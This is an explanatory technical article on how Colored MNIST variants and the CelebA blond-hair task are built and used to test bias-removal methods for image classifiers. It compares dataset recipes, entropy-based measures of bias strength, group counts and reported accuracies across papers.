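# Colored MNIST and CelebA as tests of bias removal under extreme training-set bias

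## What the two testbeds measure

Researchers use the image datasets Colored MNIST and CelebA to test whether a training method can keep a classifier from relying on a feature it should ignore. A classifier is a model, here a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Colored MNIST consists of colored handwritten digits, and in the training images each digit can be identified from its color. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and nearly all of its blond faces are labeled "female". On Colored MNIST the classifier has to identify the digit regardless of its color, and on CelebA it has to tell blond hair from other hair regardless of the person's gender.

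The failure these tests look for is easy to produce. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) gave each of the ten digits its own background color and trained a network to identify the digit. In their most biased training set, each image had its digit's color with probability 0.999. The network scored 100% on new images colored by the same rule, but only 10.4% when the test colors were assigned without regard to the digit, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The shapes were equally legible in both tests, so the network had been relying on the background color. With a probability of 0.99, which leaves about ten exceptions per thousand training images instead of one, the same network reached 89.1% on randomly colored digits.

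Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) studied such errors in *Learning Not to Learn*. They trained a network on tinted digits, then gave all the test images one training color at a time and tabulated the network's answers. The answers tended to follow the color, whatever digit the image showed. The training colors for 1 and 3 were two similar blue-greens, and the network made some of the same mistakes under both.

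### Ordinary training and the shortcut

Machine-learning researchers usually split one pool of data at random into three sets. The model learns its weights from the training set. Researchers choose settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, by results on a validation set, and they report accuracy on a test set used in neither step. With a random split, the test images follow the same coloring rule as the training images, so a model that classifies by color alone can score perfectly and the failure can go unnoticed. A bias test deliberately breaks the rule in the test images.

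Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output for image xᵢ departs from the correct label yᵢ. The formula does not distinguish a reason for the label from something that merely accompanies it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which people mostly photograph on green pasture, and camels, which they photograph in deserts. A network can reduce its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The animal is the target Y, which the classifier should predict, and the landscape is the bias attribute A, which it should not rely on. The correlation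 between them is spurious because it holds in the training set but fails in the test that matters.

How far accuracy falls depends on how the test set breaks the link between color and label. Arjovsky and colleagues built a Colored MNIST with two labels and two colors, in which color agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% expected by chance. A model that relies on color scores near chance when the test colors are random and well below chance when they are reversed, so neither score means much without knowing how the test set was colored.

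A strong link between the target and another attribute does not by itself mislead ERM. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on colored digits, 99% of which had the color linked to their digit. On a balanced test, the networks identified the digit correctly in 50.3% of cases, against 96.4% for networks trained on unbiased data. When the task was instead to identify the color, with the digit as the misleading attribute, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% after unbiased training. They concluded that a bias does harm only when the misleading attribute is easier to learn than the target. Color is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be, so Colored MNIST is a severe test of this one weakness.

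### Groups, and the examples that break the rule

A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of target and bias attribute. Two hair labels and two gender labels make four groups; ten digits and ten colors make a hundred. Bias-aligned examples follow the training-set link between Y and A, and bias-conflicting examples break it. Nam and colleagues put this as a rule of thumb that one can apply mechanically: an example is aligned if a classifier that reads only the bias attribute would get it right. Here is a toy training set of 100 photographs:

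| | Labeled female | Labeled male |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 40 (aligned) | 10 (conflicting) |
| Not blond | 10 (conflicting) | 40 (aligned) |

Groups explain why an average hides so much. The average loss that ERM minimizes is also a weighted sum over groups:

average loss = Σ_g (n_g / n) × (average loss within group g)

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size n_g. Blond men make up 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, so a classifier can get every one of them wrong and lose less than a point of average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), an ERM network averaged 94.8% accuracy on CelebA's test images but only 41.1% on the worst of the four groups. The group's small weight only partly explains this gap, because the same network had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. It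 had memorized the rare photographs but generalized poorly to new ones.

Groups that conflict with the training-set bias are not always rare. In CelebA, women without blond hair go against the link between blond hair and being female, yet they are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 training images according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024). Blond men are the rare group. In Colored MNIST, every conflicting group is small at the bias strengths that Bahng and colleagues used.

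### Measuring the bias in nats

Papers describe the strength of a bias in many ways, such as the share of aligned examples or the spread of the colors. Information theory gives one scale for all of them. The entropy of the target is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y)

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who already knows the attribute, averaged over the attribute's values:

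H(Y|A) = −Σ_a p(a) Σ_y p(y|a) ln p(y|a)

H(Y|A), the conditional entropy of the target Y given the attribute A, measures bias strength, and a smaller value means a stronger bias. Extreme bias is the case H(Y|A) = 0, where the attribute fixes the target for every training example and no conflicting examples exist.

In the toy table half the photographs show blond hair, so H(Y) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Among the women 80% are blond, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.500 nats. The value for men is the same by symmetry, so H(Y|A) ≈ 0.500. If each conflicting cell held 1 photograph and each aligned cell 49, H(Y|A) would be 0.098, and with 0 and 50 it would be 0. For the training set behind the 10.4% result, H(Y|A) is about 0.01 nats, compared with H(Y) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten equally common digits.

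H(Y|A) needs to be compared with H(Y). *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) reports an H(Y|A) of 0.36 nats for the original CelebA training set, which it calls TrainOri. Comparing this with 0.693 nats, the maximum for a binary label, overstates the bias. Only about 15% of the images show blond hair, so H(Y) is just 0.42 nats, and knowing the gender label removes only 0.06 nats. Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased when H(Y|A) is close to zero, and the original CelebA hardly meets that standard. ERM still fails on its worst group, which is possible because entropy averages over all the images. The many women without blond hair keep it high, and the shortage of blond men barely affects it.

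Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For bias removal the quantities are the attribute and the network's features, Z, which are the numbers that the network computes from an image and hands to its last, classifying layer:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

In the toy table, features that copy the gender label have I(Z;A) = 0.693, and features that are the same for every photograph have I(Z;A) = 0. Features that copy the hair color exactly and encode nothing else have I(Z;A) ≈ 0.193, because hair color is correlated with gender in this set. On a test set with four equal groups, those same features would have I(Z;A) = 0. The value of I(Z;A) therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. Li and colleagues, for instance, estimate it on the training set.

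### Why researchers use a pair

The digits in Colored MNIST come from MNIST. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, all scaled to one size and centered. The original images have no color, so researchers who add it can set how closely it tracks the digit, from not at all to almost perfectly, without changing the shapes. Recipes differ from paper to paper. At the same 99% share of aligned images, the ERM network of Nam and colleagues scored 50.3% on the balanced test, and that of Bahng and colleagues scored 89.1%. "Colored MNIST" therefore refers to a family of tests, and results on one do not transfer to another.

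CelebA comes from MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The laboratory's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, taken from the internet and labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including blond hair and gender. The link between these two attributes occurs naturally in the photographs. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of the images labeled blond show women. Experimenters can change the bias only by leaving photographs out. Li and colleagues made an extreme version, TrainEx, by removing every image that conflicted with the bias.

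Gender is also a different kind of shortcut from color. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a network has to combine many facial features to infer gender, none of them decisive alone, and predicts that models will exploit it less. Gender may also be hard to separate from the target. Kim and colleagues found that removing age from features improved gender classification much less than removing color improved digit classification. They attributed this to age and gender being related, whereas color is unrelated to the digit.

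Bahng and colleagues test on both synthetic and realistic biases because synthetic ones are easier to control and realistic ones are closer to those found in practice. An unbiased set of real photographs takes a lot of work to build, since someone must find or create the rare cases. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on classification under spurious correlations, still describes CelebA as a standard benchmark.

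Recognizing blond hair in CelebA is no longer hard. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL, a general model that takes images and text, recognized blond hair on 96.6% of the dataset's blond men with no training for the task. Training a classifier on CelebA's skewed images tests how a training method handles data in which the wrong cue predicts the label. This is even clearer in Colored MNIST, where anyone who knows that color is the wrong cue can convert the images to gray.

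### Good predictions for every group, or features without the attribute

Papers on bias removal pursue two aims, often under the same word. One is group performance: the classifier should predict well on every group, the rare ones included. The other is attribute removal: the features should carry no information about the attribute, so that I(Z;A) = 0. Li and colleagues sort methods by this difference and study those that aim at attribute removal. Kim and colleagues state that aim as a training objective:

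minimize (classification loss) + λ · I(Z;A)

The constant λ sets how much the penalty weighs against accuracy. The reasoning behind the penalty is that the last layer receives only the features, so if they carry no information about color, the training data have no color bias for that layer.

Achieving either aim does not guarantee the other. For example, a network whose features take the same value for every photograph has I(Z;A) = 0, but its last layer must give every photograph the same answer. If that answer is "not blond", the network's average accuracy on CelebA's test set is about 87%, but its accuracy is 0% on both blond men and blond women.

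Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report the reverse case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a network that ERM had trained on biased data and replaced its last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression to the network's features on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose to match or beat that of methods designed to improve it. The features themselves did not change, so they contained as much information about the attribute as before. On a colored MNIST, the digit could be recovered from the features even when the original network had scored 0% on its worst group. The method does need held-out examples that break the link between attribute and label, and under extreme bias the training set contains none.

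Izmailov and colleagues used this repair to ask where the gains of specialized methods come from. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, correlates with the type of bird, ERM reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, reached 90.6%. After both networks received a new last layer, ERM reached 91.1% and Group DRO 90%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how its last layer weighted the features, and its features were no better. High worst-group accuracy is thus poor evidence that the features no longer encode the attribute. To check whether they do, Izmailov and colleagues train a separate linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features.

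Judging a classifier by attribute removal can penalize correct answers. Demographic parity, the fairness criterion that Li and colleagues connect with attribute removal, requires a classifier to give each answer equally often for men and women. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that never makes a mistake violates this criterion. Someone who wants hair recognition to work on men will care about accuracy in each group, while someone who must share features without disclosing gender will care about I(Z;A) and may have to accept lower accuracy.

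The aim of an experiment shapes each later step. The experimenter first builds the data, by coloring digits or selecting photographs, and then sets the strength of the bias. If the claim concerns extreme bias, H(Y|A) is set to 0, so that the attribute A fully determines the label Y in the training set. The aim also determines whether to report accuracy by group, an estimate of I(Z;A), or both. The experimenter then chooses baselines, always including ERM, and tunes the methods. During tuning, a validation set with bias-conflicting examples can inadvertently provide information that the training set lacks. The results can be interpreted only after these steps, and the experimenter must still check how far they generalize, because the digit colors are artificial and some of the hair labels are wrong.

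## Building a Colored MNIST training set

Two papers report average accuracy on datasets that both abbreviate as CMNIST, but the datasets differ, so the accuracies can't be used to compare the methods. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report 69.7% for their best method in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) report 90.9% for the best method in their comparison in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Medina and colleagues use a dataset with deliberate label errors, which limit any classifier that ignores color to 75% accuracy, while the other dataset has no such errors. The datasets also differ in their number of classes and in how the test images are colored.

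MNIST stores each pixel as a gray value, which can be scaled to a number g between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let c be a color, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. Replacing each pixel with g·c produces a colored digit on black, and g + (1 − g)·c produces a white digit on a colored background. Recipes for Colored MNIST differ in how they choose c, and some also change the label.

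### Noise around ten mean colors

Kim and colleagues built their training sets in this way:

1. Choose ten distinct colors and give one to each digit y as its mean color μ_y.
2. For each training image, draw a color from a normal distribution with mean μ_y and variance σ², and color the digit with it.
3. For each test image, pick one of the ten mean colors at random, whatever the digit, and add noise of the same variance.

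They used seven variances, from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. A smaller variance keeps each digit closer to its own color, which strengthens the bias. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) uses the same seven values. Li and colleagues used 50,000 training and 10,000 test images and extended the series down to zero.

No image in this recipe is an exception by design, so bias strength depends on how far the ten clouds of colors overlap. When the digits are equally common, the probability of digit y given an observed color a is

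p(y|a) = exp(−‖a − μ_y‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−‖a − μ_k‖² / 2σ²)

If a color a lies near one digit's mean color and many standard deviations from the other nine means, the probability of that digit given a is almost 1. H(Y|A), the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the color is known, is therefore close to zero when the closest two means are several standard deviations apart, even though the variance is still above zero.

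Kim and colleagues gave the digits 1 and 3 similar blue-greens, with RGB values of (0, 128, 128) and (0, 149, 182). These colors are about 58 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. The variances must refer to the 0-to-1 scale, since a variance of 0.02 would be invisible on the 0-to-255 scale. At σ² = 0.02 the standard deviation is 0.14, so the two means are only 1.6 standard deviations apart. Someone who knows that a digit is a 1 or a 3 and guesses from the color alone would be wrong about 21% of the time. This pair alone makes H(Y|A) at least 0.09 nats. At σ² = 0.001 the means are seven standard deviations apart and the pair contributes about 0.0001 nats. Most of the change in bias strength thus falls in the range that the seven original training sets leave out.

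Bias strength depends as much on the spacing of the mean colors as on the variance σ², so two training sets with the same σ² can differ in bias. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) spreads the ten mean colors as far apart as possible, which lowers H(Y|A) at any given noise level. A paper that uses this recipe should print its ten RGB values.

H(Y|A) is easy to get wrong because it depends on what counts as the attribute A. If A is the index of the mean color, H(Y|A) is zero at every variance, because each digit has one mean. If A is the exact color, nearly every training image has its own color, so a table of digits against colors again gives zero. The overlap between the digits' colors appears only if one uses the formula above or sorts the colors into bins, as Kim and colleagues did with eight levels per channel when they trained a network to predict the color.

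The other mistake is confusing the variance of the noise with its standard deviation. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* gives the standard deviation, as do Nam and colleagues, whose recipe comes next. A standard deviation of 0.02 is a variance of 0.0004, one fiftieth of 0.02. The text of *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* defines the seven values as variances, but its results table labels them σ, the usual symbol for standard deviation.

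### A fixed share of exceptions

Nam and colleagues control the bias by the number of images that break the rule:

1. Draw ten RGB values at random, keep them for all experiments, and pair each with one digit.
2. Choose the share p of bias-aligned images: 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5%.
3. Color each aligned image with its digit's color and each conflicting image with one of the other nine, chosen evenly.
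4. Add a little normal noise to every color, with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 0.05.
5. Build a test set in which every pair of digit and color is equally common.

The noise hardly matters at this size. At 99% aligned images, ERM scored between 49.7% and 51.0% on the balanced test at all four noise levels. Bias strength then depends on p alone. With equally common digits and conflicts spread over nine colors,

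H(Y|A) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 9)

For p = 0.99, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.068, which add up to 0.078 nats out of a possible 2.30. Spreading the conflicting images of each digit over different wrong colors raises the total, which would be 0.056 nats if they all had the same wrong color.

The actual share of conflicting images in a training set may differ from its nominal share. *CosFairNet* (2024) gives exact counts for training sets of 55,000 images. The set with a nominal 1% of conflicting images has 491 of them, or 0.89%, and those with a nominal 0.5%, 2% and 5% have 249, 986 and 2,449. Each count is about nine tenths of the nominal number. Drawing the color of each intended conflicting image from all ten colors would produce this pattern, since one draw in ten returns the digit's own color. The effect on H(Y|A) is small (0.071 instead of 0.078 at the nominal 1%), but counting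 the conflicting images in the finished dataset is easy and gives the exact share.

Papers also mix up credit for the recipes. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) attributes its Colored MNIST to Kim and colleagues but sets the bias by a percentage of conflicting images, as Nam and colleagues did. A citation therefore doesn't reliably show which dataset a paper used.

### Colored backgrounds

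Bahng and colleagues built Biased MNIST by coloring the image backgrounds. Each image gets the color assigned to its digit with probability ρ and one of the other nine colors otherwise, so ρ = 0.1 removes the bias. They trained at ρ = 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) uses the same four values and builds its test set with ρ = 0.1.

The formula for H(Y|A) also holds with ρ in place of p, so we can compare the two datasets by bias strength. The accuracies below are for ERM on test images whose colors are unrelated to the digits. The last column comes from *Bias In, Bias Out?*, a later paper that trains on Biased MNIST.

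| Aligned share | Bias strength (nats) | Colored digit, Nam and colleagues | Colored background, Bahng and colleagues | Colored background, *Bias In, Bias Out?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.308 | 77.6% | – | – |
| 98% | 0.142 | 62.3% | – | – |
| 99% | 0.078 | 50.3% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| 99.5% | 0.042 | 35.3% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| 99.7% | 0.027 | – | 33.4% | 66.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.010 | – | 10.4% | 10.0% |

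At equal bias strength, values in the two colored-background columns are much higher than those in the colored-digit column. The color's placement may not be the reason for the gap, because the networks also differ. Nam and colleagues used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, and Bahng and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network.

The 99.7% row is harder to explain. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses the architecture of Bahng and colleagues on their dataset, yet its ERM baseline reaches 66.1%, compared with their 33.4%. The remaining possible causes are chance and training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. The method by Bahng and colleagues reached 64.2% at this setting, which is about 31 points above their own baseline but about 2 points below the newer one. Baselines copied from an earlier paper are therefore unreliable on this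 dataset, especially where accuracy falls steeply with ρ.

Where the color is placed can still change which methods perform well. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) tests several methods on colored digits and on colored backgrounds, using the same type of network and number of epochs. PGI, a method that pushes a network toward similar predictions for different groups within a class, had the best unbiased accuracy on colored digits at aligned shares of 98% and 99.5%, but did badly on colored backgrounds.

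At high ρ, the ninety conflicting groups contain few images. In a training set of 60,000 images, ρ = 0.99 yields about 600 conflicting images, or six or seven per group. At ρ = 0.999 there are about 60, so at least a third of those groups are empty. Any method that needs examples from every group therefore fails even before ρ reaches 1. At ρ = 1, every image is aligned and H(Y|A) is zero. The recipe with noisy mean colors produces the same dataset when its variance is zero, apart from the choice of colors and, for Biased MNIST, their placement.

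### Two environments and noisy labels

Arjovsky and colleagues designed their Colored MNIST for a different question. Their method, IRM, looks for features whose link with the label stays the same across several training sets, or environments, so they needed at least two environments in which color predicts the label to different degrees. The recipe runs as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
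2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y.
3. Copy y into a color code z, and flip z with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Color the image red if z = 1 and green if z = 0.

The label flips and color flips determine how accurate a classifier can be if it uses only shape or only color. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for which half of the digits an image belongs to and one for its color. A classifier that uses only shape can at best recover the preliminary label. Step 2 flips that label in a quarter of the images, at random and independently of shape, so the classifier is right at most 75% of the time in every environment. A classifier that uses only color is right whenever z was not flipped, which is 80% and 90% of the time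 in the two training environments (85% on average if they are of equal size) and 10% in the test environment.

Using both cues does not improve on 85% accuracy in training. Color is right and shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while shape is right and color wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Because label noise makes shape less reliable than color, the best rule for the pooled training data always follows color. ERM therefore fails here even though 15% of the training images conflict with the bias, a far larger share than in the ten-digit recipes.

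The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. If someone colors the images by the preliminary label instead of the final one, color agrees with the final label only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time in the environment where color is more reliable, and 65% in the other. Shape, at 75%, is then the stronger cue in both, so color no longer works as a shortcut.

Pooling the environments gives a bias strength of

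H(Y|A) = −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 ≈ 0.42 nats

out of a maximum of 0.693. By this measure the bias is mild, and the ten-digit sets above come much closer to the extreme. In the test environment, H(Y|A) is 0.33 nats, exactly as in the training environment with 90% agreement. Conditional entropy is the same whether red goes with 1 or with 0, so it does not register the reversal that makes this test so hard.

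Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies for small fully connected networks:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape-only model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% exceeds 85%, the most any classifier could reach on new images from the training environments, so the network must have memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy fell four points between training and test, which indicates that it still used color to some degree. Its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs, compared with 0.6 for ERM.

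The 75% limit applies only to classifiers that ignore color. In the test environment, a classifier that predicts the opposite of the label associated with each color in training is right 90% of the time. A test score above 75% therefore suggests that the classifier is using color in reverse, which can happen if someone tunes a method on the test environment.

The recipe is not useful at extreme bias, because reaching H(Y|A) = 0 requires setting the color flips to zero in both training environments. Color would then determine the label in the same way in both, so IRM would have no difference between them to use.

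Later papers changed the recipe in ways that shift the scores:

- *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the sizes of the environments as 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 images. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) gives 25,000, 25,000 and 20,000. Both credit Arjovsky and colleagues.
- *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) uses a single training set with 90% agreement and lets color agree with the label half the time in the test. A color-only classifier then scores 50% instead of 10%.
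- *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds three variants. In one of them, CS-CMNIST, color and label become linked through the selection of images, so the probability of a label given an image is the same in every environment. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* also describes a CS-CMNIST, but with ten classes and ten colors.

The choice of network also affects the scores. Medina and colleagues used the environment splits of Arjovsky and colleagues but trained a ResNet-50, a much larger network pretrained on photographs. Their ERM baseline averaged 33.0% and their IRM baseline 65.1%. A method that scores 30% would beat the earlier paper's ERM baseline but not this one.

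### Five classes

A five-class version has become common in work on worst-group accuracy. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) merges the digits into the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 and gives each pair a color. In the main experiments, 99.5% of each class's training images get the class color and the rest get a random one. The labels contain no deliberate errors, and the validation and test images get random colors from the same five.

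The dataset also depends on whether the "random" colors include the class's own color. If they do, as the description in *Correct-N-Contrast* suggests, the true aligned share is 99.6% and H(Y|A) is about 0.032 nats. Kirichenko and colleagues follow this recipe but color the exceptions with only the other four colors, which gives 0.038 nats at an aligned share of 99.5%. The maximum for five equally common classes is 1.61 nats.

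*Correct-N-Contrast* lists #ff0000 for the digits 0 and 1 and #ff0018 for 8 and 9, and describes the second color as purple. The two codes differ by only 24 of 255 steps in the blue channel, so a person would see both as red. A network can in principle still separate them because the recipe adds no noise, but anyone who copies the list gets two classes whose color shortcut is harder to learn than that of the other three.

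Garg and colleagues, using figures from earlier papers, report that ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 20.1% on this version. A classifier that used only color would score about the same when five colors occur at random. The bias is much easier to correct in less extreme versions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when the share of aligned images was below 95%, retraining the last layer brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained on data with no correlation between color and label.

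*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) uses a five-class dataset, as *Correct-N-Contrast* does, with one task for the even digits and one for the odd digits. It replaces 25% of the correct labels with a random other label, which gives the same 75% ceiling as the dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues. Color matches the resulting label 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Images have five channels, one per color, instead of red, green and blue, so the channel that holds a digit gives its color.

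### A reference without color

Every recipe needs a reference model that has no access to the shortcut, because the limits of "near 100%" and "75%" assume perfect digit recognition, which a real network does not achieve. The usual choice is ERM trained and tested on gray images, with which Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 73.0%. A network that places a digit in the correct half with probability q scores 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q against the noisy labels, so 73.0% corresponds to q = 0.96. The missing two points come from misread digits, so other methods should be compared with 73%, not 75%.

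Kim and colleagues also trained a model on gray images, and in most of their experiments their own method did slightly better. They took this as a sign that their method encouraged the network to extract more informative features. Another explanation is that conversion to gray does not remove the bias completely, because colors differ in brightness. With the standard conversion weights, the color of the digit 1 becomes a gray level of about 90 and that of the digit 3 about 108. Brightness therefore still predicts the digit to some extent in the training images and misleads the network in the test. Kim and colleagues found a stronger form of this problem in photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, where networks trained on gray images remained biased.

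The original MNIST images avoid this difficulty and are the safer reference when the color is on the digit. A network trained on images with randomly assigned colors is a good second reference, because it shows how well the same architecture performs when color is present but doesn't help predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues report such a model for the five-class version, and Nam and colleagues report one for ten digits.

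### The recipes side by side

The ceiling in this table is the accuracy of a perfect classifier that uses only the shape of the digit.

| Recipe | Classes | Bias control | Test colors | Ceiling | Papers that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around ten mean colors | 10 | Color variance, 0.02 to 0.05, later down to 0 | Random mean color plus the same noise | Near 100% | Kim and colleagues; *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*; *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*; Li and colleagues |
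| Colored digit, fixed share of exceptions | 10 | Aligned share, 95% to 99.5% | Unrelated to the digit | Near 100% | Nam and colleagues; *CosFairNet*; *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*; *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* |
| Colored background (Biased MNIST) | 10 | ρ, 0.99 to 0.999 | Unrelated to the digit (ρ = 0.1) | Near 100% | Bahng and colleagues; *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*; *Bias In, Bias Out?* |
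| Two environments, noisy labels | 2 | Color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time | Agree 10% of the time | 75% | Arjovsky and colleagues; *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*; Medina and colleagues |
| One training set, noisy labels | 2 | Color agrees with the label 90% of the time | Agree 50% of the time | 75% | *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* |
| Pairs of digits | 5 | Aligned share, 99.5% in the main version | Random among five colors | Near 100% | *Correct-N-Contrast*; Kirichenko and colleagues; Garg and colleagues |
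| Even or odd digits, noisy labels | 5 | Color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time | Agree 10% of the time | 75% | *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* |

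## Setting up the CelebA blond-hair task

To set up a test on CelebA, an experimenter chooses a target attribute and a bias attribute from the dataset's labels, then decides which photographs to keep.

### The photographs and their labels

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA from 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people in CelebFaces, an older collection of celebrity faces. A professional labeling company labeled each photograph for 40 attributes, about eight million labels in all, and marked five key points on each face. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that nobody described how the company assigned the attribute values and that some are wrong. The license allows only non-commercial research, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022).

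CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, and Liu and colleagues split it by person. They trained their networks on the first 8,000 people (about 160,000 images), used the next 1,000 to fit simpler classifiers to the networks' features, and tested on the remaining 1,000 or so. Later researchers use the middle group as a validation set. Since no person appears in two groups, a network cannot get a test image right by recognizing someone whose hair color it learned in training.

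Blond hair was already easy to classify by the usual measure, accuracy. Liu and colleagues' system was right 95% of the time, although always answering "not blond" would have been right about 87% of the time.

### The task and its four groups

Sagawa and colleagues turned the dataset into a bias test without changing the images. They kept the official split and made the attribute *Blond_Hair* the target and the attribute *Male* the bias attribute. The group counts in *ExMap* are:

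| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Anyone who loads the data can check the counts against this table. Each column adds up to the size of its split, and the two rows for men add up to the 68,261, 8,458 and 7,715 men listed in *SwordBench* (2026). A published count of 2,880 blond women in the test set must be wrong, because it would make the groups add up to 400 images too many.

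Sagawa and colleagues call the second class "dark", but it contains every image without the blond label, including those of gray-haired and bald people. In *SwordBench*, men make up 85% of the people labeled gray-haired and 99.6% of those labeled bald, so some of the cues that correctly indicate "not blond" are linked to gender.

All three splits have nearly the same skew, with blond men making up about 0.9% of each. Sagawa and colleagues could build balanced validation and test sets for Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, but they could not produce more photographs of blond men for CelebA. The validation set has only 182 such photographs and the test set only 180, and some of these may show the same man.

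The *Male* label is also only one way to describe the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiment with *Wearing_Lipstick* in its place and added four attributes that have little to do with hair, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which gave their Group DRO method 64 groups to handle. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the *Male* label and 37.8% for ERM, so an imperfect substitute for the bias attribute gave most of the gain.

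### How strongly gender predicts hair color

In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.03% of the men are blond, and women make up 58.1% of the images. The uncertainty about hair color that remains once gender is known is, in nats:

H(Y|woman) = −0.242 ln 0.242 − 0.758 ln 0.758 ≈ 0.553

H(Y|man) = −0.0203 ln 0.0203 − 0.9797 ln 0.9797 ≈ 0.099

H(Y|A) = 0.581 × 0.553 + 0.419 × 0.099 ≈ 0.36

The 0.06 nats that gender removes, out of 0.42, are one seventh of the total uncertainty about hair color.

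Most men in CelebA are not blond, and neither are three quarters of the women, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Applied literally, the rule of thumb from Nam and colleagues would therefore make all the non-blond images aligned and all the blond ones conflicting. Papers on CelebA instead use the direction of the correlation between gender and hair color. Li and colleagues, for example, count blond women and non-blond men as aligned, and non-blond women and blond men as conflicting.

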